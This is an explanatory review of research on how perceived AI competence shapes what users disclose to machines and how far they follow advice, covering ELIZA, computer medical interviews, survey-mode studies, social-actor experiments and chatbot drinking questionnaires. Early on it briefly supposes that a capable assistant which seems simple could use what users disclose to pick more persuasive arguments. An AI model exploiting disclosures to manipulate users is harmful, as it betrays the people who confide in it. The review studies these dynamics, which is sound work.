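# How perceived AI competence shapes what users disclose and how they are influenced

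## The question, the terms and how they are measured

How competent people think a machine is can affect both what they tell it and how far they follow its advice. For example, someone who normally uses a kitchen speaker's assistant for timers and recipes might ask it whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so the question strongly suggests a psychiatric diagnosis, although the person would probably describe it as a question about a painkiller. The assistant's answer may then influence whether the person takes the ibuprofen.

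Self-disclosure means telling another party something about oneself, and researchers measure it by amount, intimacy and honesty. A user who tells an assistant about a prescription has disclosed it. If the assistant then works out the illness, which the user never stated, it has made an inference. Reliance means adopting or acting on a system's advice, whether or not the advice is correct.

Perceived competence is how able a user believes a system to be. Actual capability is what the system can do, including inferring, remembering and persuading. Nearly all chatbots before 2022 were scripted chatbots, programs that answer from prewritten patterns. A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. A manufacturer can replace a scripted chatbot with a language-model assistant and keep the same name and voice,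 which sharply increases actual capability but may leave perceived competence unchanged.

| | Can do little | Can do a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Seems simple | A talking timer. Users expect little and get little. | The case that causes worry. Users talk as if to a timer, and the system can infer, remember and persuade. |
| Seems competent | An overrated machine. Users may follow bad advice. | Users know roughly what they are dealing with, and can be careful if they choose. |

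Users could plausibly end up in the worrying cell through habit. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier interviews with users of Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, who kept running into the systems' limits and fell back on giving them menial jobs. That habit could easily persist after the systems improve.

The asymmetry claim is that people confide more in a machine that seems simple but are influenced more by one that seems competent. Each half needs its own evidence, because either could be false while the other is true. Perceived competence might well increase disclosure, since people tell doctors things they tell nobody else, partly because doctors know what to do with the information. A machine that seems simple might also be more persuasive, because people are not on guard against it.

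If both halves are true, users will disclose a great deal to a capable assistant that seems simple, but it will influence them less for as long as it seems simple. The worry that such an assistant will manipulate users therefore depends on a further assumption, for instance that it uses what they disclose to choose better arguments, or that they think more highly of it once the subject turns to medicine.

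Both halves of the claim are comparisons, so it matters what is being compared. The claim about disclosure is that people would confide less in a cleverer machine. An experiment that compares a machine with a human interviewer can show that people confide more in machines, but it cannot test that claim.

### Warmth and competence

Competence is one of two dimensions on which people judge each other. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) defines warmth as perceived intent (friendliness, sincerity, trustworthiness) and competence as perceived ability (intelligence, skill, efficacy). The reasoning is that people need to judge whether a stranger means well and whether the stranger can act on their intentions. In research the paper reviews, the two dimensions account for 82% of the variance in how people perceive everyday social behaviour.

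The stereotype content model applies this to social groups and links each of the four combinations of high and low ratings to a different emotion. Americans in the surveys admired groups they rated high on both dimensions, such as the middle class. They pitied older people, whom they saw as warm but not competent, and envied the rich, whom they saw as competent but cold. They felt contempt for groups they rated low on both, such as homeless people.

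People judge machines on the same two dimensions, warmth and competence. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 people. On five-point scales, participants rated virtual assistants 3.11 for warmth and 3.68 for competence. They rated game-playing systems about as competent but much less warm. Participants also rated a system as more competent when it acted on its own initiative. A game partner that moved unprompted scored 3.68, compared with 3.36 for one that waited for a button press. A kitchen assistant that speaks only when spoken to may therefore seem less competent than its underlying model is.

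In the last of these studies, participants played for money. Each round, a player had ten tokens and could pass any number of them to an AI partner, and each token passed was multiplied by five. In the first round, people who rated the partner as warmer passed more, while rated competence made no detectable difference. By the second round, after some experience of the partner, competence also predicted how much people passed, though less strongly than warmth. These results complicate a claim stated only in terms of competence, because how people first treat a machine may depend more on whether it seems well-meaning than on whether it seems clever.

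### Making a machine seem clever

To test the asymmetry claim, a researcher has to change perceived competence while holding everything else constant. There are several ways to do this, but none fully isolates perceived competence.

The easiest way to vary perceived competence is to change how the system is described. Khadpe and colleagues told participants that a travel-booking bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The bot was actually a team of customer-support workers typing replies, who did not know which description each participant had read. Before the conversation, the descriptions worked as intended: people expected usability, which the researchers used as a proxy for competence, to be 3.10 out of 5 for the bots described as more able and 2.41 for the others. Afterwards the order reversed, with 4.02 for the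 bots described as less able and 3.58 for the others, probably because human-level service was a pleasant surprise from a bot described as less able. A study that varies only the description and then lets people talk for fifteen minutes may therefore end with the opposite perceptions from those it began with, and a disclosure made halfway through cannot be matched to either measurement.

Behaviour is harder for participants to discount because they see it in every reply. Researchers can vary conversational relevance, which is how well replies fit what the user has just said and so suggest understanding, or they can instruct a language model to be more or less capable. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show different levels of warmth and competence, setting each separately at three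 levels for 58 participants. But a bot that behaves more competently usually gives better answers, so people who follow it more may be responding to the quality of the advice and not to any belief about the bot.

Source labels, such as "expert AI" or "human", avoid that problem by changing only what people are told about who or what produced a message. Every reader sees the same message, so any difference in reliance must come from the label. The method suits persuasion better than confiding, because people need something to talk to when they confide. The labels "human" and "AI" also suggest differences other than ability. Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, had 400 US residents play a trust game, in which one player hands over money hoping a partner will return some of it. Players trusted AI partners less than human ones, and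 the gap was widest when the partner seemed cold.

These methods are not interchangeable, because a description changes expectations, behaviour changes the product, and a label changes the supposed author. A manipulation can also fail to change the perception it was meant to change. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Those who saw three thought it more versatile, but the effect on perceived intelligence was small and did not survive correction for the number of tests. The study measured perceived intelligence separately, using five pairs of adjectives such as incompetent and competent. Without that measure, the researchers could have mistaken a study of versatility for a study of competence. Ratings are also limited because people struggle to put their impressions of AI into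 words, so Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked some 12,000 Americans for metaphors instead.

A deeper problem is that "seems competent", "seems warm" and "seems human" tend to move together. Psychologists have long known of a halo effect, in which a person who seems good in one respect gets credit in others. In Kadambi and colleagues' data on a chatbot, turning competence from its lowest to its highest setting raised rated competence by about 3.0 points on a seven-point scale and rated warmth by 0.9. Turning up warmth raised rated warmth by 2.8 and rated competence by 0.4. It also made the chatbot seem more human, by 1.3 points, whereas competence had no reliable effect on that rating. The relation between competence and warmth need not be linear. In *The silicon service spectrum*, people saw moderately competent chatbots as warmer than those at either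 extreme of competence.

The topic of conversation also complicates measurement. Kadambi and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot as more human-like, but no more competent, when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history (4.09 against 3.32 for human-likeness). *HumT DumT* (2025) presents automatic measures of how human and how warm a model's text sounds, but it does not measure competence directly because the researchers could not separate it from the topic of the prompt. They measured social status instead, which in people is closely associated with perceived competence.

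This matters most for disclosure. A chatbot that seems more human has more social presence, the sense that someone is there, and people can feel embarrassed in front of someone. If users tell a cleverer chatbot less, the reason may be its cleverness or its social presence, and researchers can only tell which by measuring both.

### Measuring what people disclose

The simplest way to measure disclosure is to ask people about it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) averaged answers to seven questions about how comfortable people felt sharing thoughts and feelings with chatbots. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) uses similar items ("It was easy to disclose personal information in the interaction") and adds others on honesty. Such scales capture willingness and comfort, but they measure honesty poorly, since a person who was not fully truthful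 with a chatbot has good reason to answer the questionnaire the same way. They also miss disclosures that people do not notice making. For example, the person who asked about lithium might sincerely report having disclosed nothing.

Researchers can instead examine what people typed or said. *The Rise of AI Companions* sorts messages into those with sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, those that mention the user but have no such content, and those that do not mention the user. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of conversation with a robot, applies a similar three-level code to every utterance and also records whether the utterance was a response or unprompted. This second record is useful because a machine that asks more questions will get more answers, however competent it seems.

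Coding by hand is slow, so other researchers count words instead. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) estimates depth of disclosure from emotion words, first-person pronouns and message length, on the assumption that people who write more are more willing to share. This method can miss disclosures like the lithium question, which would score close to zero because it is one short line with no emotion words.

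None of these methods establishes whether people told the truth. On embarrassing subjects, many people shade their answers to look good, for instance by reporting that they drink less than they do. This is called socially desirable responding. Researchers usually can't tell how much any one person drinks, but they can still find signs of misreporting in the answers of a group.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, demonstrated this with dice. Players privately guessed the result of a roll, rolled a die on the screen and reported whether they had guessed right, with two dollars for a correct guess. Nobody could check a guess that existed only in the player's head. But luck makes one guess in six correct, and hardly anyone who wins fails to collect, so

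cheating rate = share of players claiming a win − 1/6.

Around 25% of the players lied to claim the money. In a thousand such players, luck would produce about 167 winners, but some 417 would claim the money. About 250 of those claims would be lies, though no one could tell which ones. When the researchers asked players directly whether they had reported honestly, fewer than 5% admitted to cheating.

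The randomised response technique builds the same arithmetic into the question. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* gives the example of two opposite statements, "I have used cocaine" and "I have never used cocaine". A die that only the respondent sees decides which of them the respondent marks true or false. Suppose the first statement comes up with probability *p*, and a share *π* of the group has used cocaine. The share answering "true" is then

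*t* = *πp* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*), and so *π* = (*t* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

If people respond to the first statement only when they roll a six, and 77% answer "true", then about 10% have used cocaine. One person's "true" reveals almost nothing about whether that person has.

Most chatbot studies rely on random assignment rather than dice rolls. In experiments where chatbots ask people about their drinking, for example, chance alone decides who talks to which machine. The groups should therefore drink the same amount on average, so a gap in reported drinking must come from the reporting. These experiments also assume that the group that reports more drinking is the more honest one, which survey researchers call the "more is better" assumption.

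Sometimes that assumption holds. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter and colleagues checked recent graduates' answers about their studies against university records. Graduates who answered on the web reported more sensitive information and were more accurate than those who spoke to a telephone interviewer.

But Höglinger and Jann also found a case where the assumption failed. They tested the crosswise model, a variant of randomised response in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. In a second dice game, where the software recorded each roll, about 5% of players cheated. The crosswise model overestimated this by about 8 percentage points, because roughly 12% of honest players were counted as cheats. Confusion over the instructions would be enough to cause this error. By the usual standard, the technique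 looked like the best of those tested because it produced the most confessions.

The warning also applies to machines that seem simple. People may report more drinking to such a machine because they feel free to be honest, but they may also be answering carelessly or having fun with it. A group average looks the same in each case.

### Measuring how far people follow

To measure changes in opinion, researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them read a message or talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. A control group that talks about something else shows how much answers change without the persuasion. The weakness is that people who answer the same question twice can often guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

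The influence of advice can be measured more neatly. A person makes an estimate, sees the machine's, and may then revise their own. The weight they place on the advice is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 60, sees 80 and settles on 70 has given the advice a weight of one half. Studies of teamwork look at something similar. *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, by Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, treats people's use of an AI teammate's knowledge as one part of how receptive they are to that teammate.

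Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring perceived competence or influence. Trust involves several judgements, which can differ for the same machine. Mao and colleagues' participants rated the Reddit assistant 5.40 out of 7 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for having the user's interests at heart. A single trust score would combine these judgements, and it would not measure whether anyone had changed their mind.

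Even a good measure of reliance does not show whether the reliance is harmful. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to dangerous levels, so a user who takes lithium and avoids ibuprofen because the assistant warned against it has relied on the assistant and is better off. To test whether people rely too much on a machine that seems competent, experimenters have to make some of its advice wrong.

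## Confiding in programs that understood nothing, 1966 to the 1990s

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which most histories count as the first chatbot. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a mainframe, and ELIZA printed its reply on the same sheet of paper. ELIZA could run different sets of rules, which Weizenbaum called scripts. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who says little and mostly repeats clients' words back to them.

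Weizenbaum's *ELIZA A Computer Program For the Study of Natural Language Communication* (1966) explains the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program reads from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary at the time held about 50. The keyword "you" has a list of patterns, one of which fits any sentence where "you" is followed later by "me". This pattern divides the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule attached to the pattern drops the first piece, puts "What makes you think I" before the third and ends with "you", so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". The program copies "hate" unchanged and would do the same with "owe".

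A few refinements made the program's rules harder to notice. Some keywords had priority over others, so "I know everybody laughed at me" triggered the rule for "everybody" and drew the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program also rotated its replies to avoid repeating itself. If it found no keyword, it could reply "Please go on" or return to something the user had typed earlier. Someone who had written "My mother takes care of me" might read, several lines later, "Earlier you said your mother takes care of you", as if a therapist had been listening.

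Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA on a therapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and credited it with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves.

The best-known user is Weizenbaum's secretary. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences and asked him to leave the room. He told the story to show how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding, but he was alarmed by the time he published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote his conclusion in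 *Weizenbaum's Secretary* that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Weizenbaum did not report what the secretary typed, and she may have wanted privacy simply because her employer was watching. Before other users' first conversations, Weizenbaum told them to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one and never to step out of the role. Some of what looked like confession may therefore have been acting.

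The published sample dialogue, in which a young woman says she is unhappy, is also an imperfect record. In a March 1965 version that Berry and Ciston found in the archives, she hopes to get along better with her father, but in the 1966 version it is her mother. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. There is better evidence for the program's half of the dialogue. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the recovered code, run with the 1966 script, gave the published replies in all but two places.

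Weizenbaum at first worried more about people believing programs than confiding in them. In the 1966 paper he wrote that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He reasoned that if a program could so easily seem to understand, it might also seem to have judgment worth trusting, at a time when important decisions increasingly depended on computer output. He proposed that programs reveal what they had misunderstood, which DOCTOR concealed. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR and addressed it in intimate terms. By 1976 he argued that computers ought not to make psychiatric or judicial judgments at all, even if they could reach the correct ones.

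ELIZA complicates the claim that people confide more in a machine that seems simple. It was simple, but by Weizenbaum's account it drew people in because it seemed to understand them. If he was right, perceived competence encouraged disclosure. But his secretary had seen it being built and is unlikely to have thought it clever.

### Computers that took medical histories

Psychiatrists were keener on ELIZA than Weizenbaum was. He later remembered many of those around Cambridge, Massachusetts, as "instant converts" who pressed him to develop it for their own use. But the computers that hospitals began using to collect patients' secrets showed fixed questions on a screen instead of holding a conversation, and patients answered by pressing a key.

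Warner Slack, a physician at the University of Wisconsin, built one of the first computer systems for taking medical histories. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) described a machine that asked patients about their allergies and chose each question based on the previous answer. Because allergies are not a very embarrassing subject, the study showed mainly that patients would accept being questioned by a computer.

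In *A Computer Interview for Suicide-Risk Prediction* (Greist, Gustafson and colleagues, 1973), a computer asked psychiatric patients about suicidal thoughts and plans, then estimated their risk of an attempt. It identified the patients who attempted suicide better than experienced clinicians did. This is weaker evidence of disclosure than it seems, because the computer combined the answers using a statistical formula, which may have done better than clinical judgment on the same facts. About half the patients said they would rather give such information to the computer than to a doctor. This bears more directly on confiding, but a stated preference doesn't show what patients would have held back.

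Other researchers compared what patients told a computer with what they told clinicians. Lucas, Mullin and colleagues (1977), in *Psychiatrists and a Computer as Interrogators of Patients with Alcohol-Related Illnesses*, had the same patients questioned by both. The patients reported about 30% more drinking to the computer than to the psychiatrists. Carr, Ghosh and Ancill (1983), in *Can a Computer Take a Psychiatric History?*, compared a computer's histories with those that clinicians had taken from the same people. The computer's histories included an average of five or six facts per patient that the clinician did not have. Patients may have been more willing to confide in the computer, but it also asked every question on its list, whereas a busy clinician skips some, so the clinician may never have asked about the missing facts.

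The difference also did not always appear. Skinner and Allen (1983), in *Does the Computer Make a Difference?*, randomly assigned 150 people at an addiction clinic to a computer, an interviewer or a paper form. The three groups reported much the same use of alcohol, drugs and tobacco. This may be because people who have already come to a clinic about their drinking have little left to hide from its staff.

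### Sex, drugs and survey computers

Survey researchers had larger samples and could more clearly separate the effect of the computer from that of the interviewer. In *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Tourangeau and Smith (1996) had interviewers with laptops visit more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In one group, the interviewer read the questions aloud and typed in the answers. In another, people read the questions on the screen and typed their own answers. A third group did the same but also heard the questions through headphones. Every group therefore had a computer and an interviewer in the room, but the interviewer learned the answers only in the first group.

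More people admitted to using illegal drugs when they typed the answers themselves, especially with headphones. The results on sex are more informative because arithmetic provides a check. Each new pairing of a man and a woman adds one to his count of partners and one to hers, so in a closed population with equal numbers of each, men and women must have the same average. Men nearly always report more in surveys, but the gap narrowed when people typed their own answers. This suggests that they were answering more accurately, although the check is imperfect because a sample of one county misses partners who live elsewhere. A rise in admissions alone could not show greater accuracy, because people sometimes confess falsely, as they did in Höglinger and Jann's dice game.

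Some of the largest differences in disclosure came from teenagers. In *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) gave boys aged 15 to 19 either a paper questionnaire or a computer with headphones, so no interviewer asked the questions in either group. On paper, 1.5% reported having had sex with another male, compared with 5.5% on the computer.

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, differ on how general the advantage of computers is. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self-Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 100 measures from 39 studies and found that people disclosed more to computers. The advantage was larger when the alternative was a face-to-face interview, when the questions were sensitive and when the respondents were patients, and it was smaller in the more recent studies.

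Both researchers then joined a larger review, which found a much smaller effect. Richman, Kiesler and colleagues (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of Social Desirability Distortion*, collected 673 effect sizes (differences between two groups, put on a common scale) from 61 studies. The average difference between computers and paper forms was close to zero. People distorted their answers less on computers than on paper only under certain conditions, notably when they were alone and could go back and change their answers. They also distorted their answers less on computers than in face-to-face interviews.

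Gnambs and Kaspar (2015), in *Disclosure of Sensitive Behaviors Across Self-Administered Survey Modes*, seem to contradict this. Across 460 effect sizes and more than 125,000 respondents, they found that people admitted to more on computers than on paper, especially when the behaviour was most sensitive.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each review counted. Richman and colleagues looked at distortion across many kinds of questionnaire, including scales designed to detect people who claim implausible virtue. Gnambs and Kaspar counted admissions of particular acts, such as taking drugs. People have little reason to distort an answer about being punctual, on paper or on a screen, so the average effect across mostly mild questions will be near zero even if the computer makes a real difference to the few questions that frighten people.

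### Nobody there to judge

Most of these researchers accepted the explanation that a computer cannot disapprove of what people tell it. People shade their answers because they expect the listener to think less of them. An interviewer may look surprised, or seem about to, whereas a computer shows the next question.

Tourangeau and Smith's experiment fits this well, because only the interviewer's knowledge of the answers changed. So does *Some Effects of Computerized Interviewing on Job Applicant Responses* (Martin and Nagao, 1989), in which students applied for a job through a computer, a paper form or a human interviewer. Those interviewed by a person exaggerated their grades and test scores more. The computer and the paper form gave similar results, as expected if people exaggerate because they are facing a person.

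One rival explanation, that people tell computers more because they think their answers are anonymous, cannot easily account for the Chicago results. The interviewer had come to each person's home and knew the address, whichever way the person answered. Hospital patients were not anonymous either, since their answers went to the people treating them. Anonymity does have an effect, however. *Impression Management, Social Desirability, and Computer Administration of Attitude Questionnaires* (Booth-Kewley, Edwards and Rosenfeld, 1992) found that Navy recruits who gave their names presented themselves more favourably than those who did not. Using a computer rather than paper made no difference.

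Anonymity is a better explanation for the gap between computers and paper than the absence of an interviewer, since neither method has an interviewer. A completed form lies on the table where a parent or an interviewer might read it, while an answer on a screen disappears when the next question comes up. The teenagers in Turner and colleagues' survey had good reason to care about who might see their answers. The simplest way to save the interviewer explanation is to extend it to anyone who might read the answer later, but that makes it harder to distinguish from anonymity. A small point against anonymity is that ELIZA's users left a full record on paper, and the secretary's only recorded objection was to Weizenbaum's presence in the room.

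The other rival explanation is novelty. In 1970 a computer that asked questions was a curiosity, and people may have answered freely because they were enjoying themselves or had not yet thought about where their answers went. If so, the advantage should have faded as computers became ordinary. Weisband and Kiesler did find that it was shrinking, although a change in the kinds of study being published could produce the same trend. But Gnambs and Kaspar still found an advantage in 2015, and Kreuter and colleagues found one among graduates answering on the web. Novelty may have inflated the early results, but something else must explain why the advantage persisted.

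The absence of an audience is the best of the three explanations for why people tell a machine what they would not tell an interviewer. It also suggests that people might disclose less to a machine that seems to understand them, because it may also seem able to judge them. These studies could not test that prediction because their computers all seemed about equally simple. Other researchers in the 1990s were also finding that people treat even plain computers socially, which casts some doubt on the idea that users feel nobody is there.

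In 1966, Weizenbaum had sketched an experiment that would have varied perceived competence within a single program. He asked how to degrade ELIZA's performance systematically to control how credible it seemed, and what people who knew it was a machine would come to believe about it from talking to it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for such research. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use it to study conversation, but Weizenbaum never ran his own experiments.

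## Chatbots that seem to understand, 1994 to 2022

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, who studied communication at Stanford University, and various colleagues showed that people apply social rules to computers. According to the researcher Schechtman, their method was to take a robust finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer and rerun the experiment.

In the best-known of these experiments, from 1994, Nass's team tested whether people are polite enough to a computer to judge its work more kindly when it is the one asking, as they tend to do with other people. Heyselaar (2023) describes the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). A desktop computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, marked it and praised its own teaching. The students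 then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who stayed at the first computer gave it 5.6 out of 10 on average, while those who moved gave it 4.5. The computer had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

Other experiments had similar results. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports that users treated different computer voices as different individuals, and thought praise of one voice was more valid when it came from another. Fogg (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people respond to computers socially without thinking. On this view, someone who knows that a computer has no feelings can still be polite to it, because a social cue triggers the habit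 before that knowledge comes to mind.

Youngme Moon extended the idea to confiding. People usually tell each other secrets in turns, starting with small ones. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found a similar pattern with computers. People were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer when it first revealed something about itself, and when it worked up to the intimate questions gradually. Later results on machines that disclose things about themselves are less consistent. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, a 2026 paper, cites one chatbot whose disclosures drew out deeper thoughts over time and another whose deep disclosures created no intimacy.

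These findings complicate the explanation that people confide in computers because no one is there to judge them. The students in the politeness experiment adjusted their answers to please a computer, and people who are polite to a computer may also care what it thinks of them. A chatbot that seems to understand gives them more reason to care, so it might bring back some of the embarrassment that computers removed. Moon's results suggest that people would instead tell such a chatbot more, since people also tell more to someone who takes part in the conversation. The social-rules theory is compatible with both outcomes, so it can't predict whether people will tell a cleverer chatbot more or less.

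The theory has also lost some support. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, where the original comparison used 20, and both groups rated the computer 5.7. The first result may have been a fluke, but Heyselaar thinks it more likely that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. People today may also assume that all computers share data, in which case moving to another room would not make them feel free to criticise. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give off richer social cues. The evidence on robots is less favourable to the theory. In *One size fits all* (2026), people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

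### Who people thought was listening

Researchers at the University of Southern California tried to build an interviewer that could establish rapport without a human listening. Their system, SimSensei, displayed an animated woman called Ellie, who asked questions aloud, nodded and offered sympathy ("I'm sorry to hear that"). She began with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with cheerful questions about what people were proud of.

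In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues used Ellie to separate what people believed about their interviewer from what was true. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and told some that artificial intelligence ran the interview, and others that Ellie was "like a puppet", controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, software ran some of the interviews, and a hidden human operator chose Ellie's lines in the rest. Some participants in each group were therefore wrong about whether a person was listening.

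People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of the interviewer's bad opinion than those who thought a person was in control (16.5 against 18.6 on a scale of that fear). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that detects attempts to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). The paper reports the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its means and standard errors imply about 0.4. Who really controlled Ellie had no detectable effect on either score.

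These scores measure reluctance to disclose, not disclosure itself. Gale Lucas and the same team studied behaviour in another paper, apparently with the same 239 recruits. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that people showed more intense sadness on video when they thought only a computer was present. Ellie asked them, among other things, what they felt guilty about and what they wished they could erase from memory. One participant who had heard about the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

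This is stronger evidence for the audience explanation than the older survey experiments provide, because Ellie looked and behaved the same whatever people believed. But Gratch and colleagues analysed only 154 of the 239 participants. They excluded sessions where the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, which is fairly harmless, but they also excluded participants who answered incorrectly when asked who had controlled Ellie. Someone who felt judged by the "computer" might have concluded that a person was behind it and been excluded as a result, which would make the computer group look less fearful than it was.

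The experiment compares a supposed human with a supposed machine rather than a simple machine with a clever one, but one of its minor results bears on the second comparison. The software made more mistakes than the human operators, and participants rated the software-run Ellie less usable (67 against 74). If people feel safer with a clumsy machine, they should have feared the software's opinion less, but their average fear was slightly higher with the software (18.0) than with the human operators (17.2), a difference well within chance. The people in the computer group had also heard that Ellie used artificial intelligence to understand their speech, so Ellie did not have to seem simple for them to relax, as long as they thought no person was listening.

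*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) then tested whether rapport increases disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity. Twenty-four members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan each answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on the official military health form, on an anonymous version of it and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. On average they reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the interviewer.

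The gap was smaller in a second sample of 126 serving and former members of the military, who reported 1.05 symptoms on the anonymous form and 1.21 to the interviewer (p = 0.08). The gap was clear only among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.17 on the form and 0.53 to the interviewer. But everyone filled in the form before the interview, so they may have mentioned things to the interviewer because the form had reminded them. They could also talk at length in the interview, and a person who would tick "no" for nightmares on a form may remember one while talking about sleep.

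Even so, the result does not fit well with the idea that people always disclose less to a better listener. Lucas and colleagues also cite experiments in which virtual interviewers that nodded and murmured at fitting moments created more rapport than those that did so at random, and prompted people to disclose. Longer use may counteract this effect. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which patients became less candid the longer they used a virtual human, while patients using a text system became more candid.

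### Small talk before questions about drinking

In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment close to the one Weizenbaum had sketched in 1966. They made a scripted chatbot seem better or worse at conversation, then had it ask everyone the same questions. It is the most direct test from this period of whether people confide less in a machine that seems to understand them.

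The researchers analysed data from 165 students on an introductory course at a large American university, after dropping 33 who failed attention checks. Of the 165, 114 talked to a chatbot, which began with small talk about classes and hobbies. If a student named swimming as a favourite outdoor activity, the relevant version might reply, "Water sports are fun. How often do you go?" The generic version asked "What else do you enjoy doing?" whatever the student had typed. Both versions paused before each reply and showed bouncing dots, as if someone were typing.

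After the small talk, the two versions were identical. They asked students how many drinks they had in a typical week, how many times they had been drunk in the past 30 days, how much fruit and vegetables they had eaten the day before, and how often they had exercised that week. Any difference in the answers therefore had to come from the impression the small talk left or from chance. The remaining 51 students answered the same questions in an online survey or face to face with a 34-year-old man in professional dress.

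| Average reported | Face to face | Relevant chatbot | Generic chatbot | Online survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days drunk in the past month | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Servings of fruit and vegetables yesterday | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Days of exercise in the past week | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Students who had talked to the relevant chatbot reported 1.6 fewer days drunk. To judge how large that is, one can divide it by the typical spread of the answers. The standard deviation was 4.8 days with the generic chatbot and 3.0 with the relevant one, so the effect size is

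*d* = (4.2 − 2.6) / √((4.8² + 3.0²) / 2) = 1.6 / 4.0 = 0.4.

Psychologists usually call this a small to medium effect. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.1 days, so the true difference could be trivial or very large.

Schuetzler and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only chance differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. They reported p = 0.019 for days drunk. A two-tailed test would give about 0.04, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in weekly drinks, about 0.2 standard deviations, is not significant on either test (p = 0.11 one-tailed, 0.22 two-tailed). Answers about food and exercise did not differ reliably, which fits the theory, since few people are embarrassed by such questions.

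Drinking was not very embarrassing to these students either. When the researchers asked 138 others how comfortable they would feel answering truthfully, on a scale from 1 to 6, the average was 4.67 for drinking and 5.16 for health. The effect might be larger for something people really want to hide.

Nobody knew how much the students actually drank, and random assignment can put a few more heavy drinkers in one group by chance. With answers this uneven, that would be enough to move the average. The researchers also acknowledged that the students who reported more drinking might have been exaggerating. Some may have typed whatever came to mind because they were bored by a program that ignored what they said.

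The online survey makes the result harder to interpret. A survey form has less social presence than either chatbot, so on the researchers' theory it should have drawn the most admissions. But students who took the survey reported 2.5 days drunk, almost exactly the same as the relevant chatbot's users, and the generic chatbot's 4.2 looks odd by comparison. Weekly drinks fit the theory better, because the survey's 5.4 is close to the generic chatbot's 5.9, and both are higher than the relevant chatbot's 4.4. With only 51 students divided between the survey and the face-to-face interview, either pattern could be chance.

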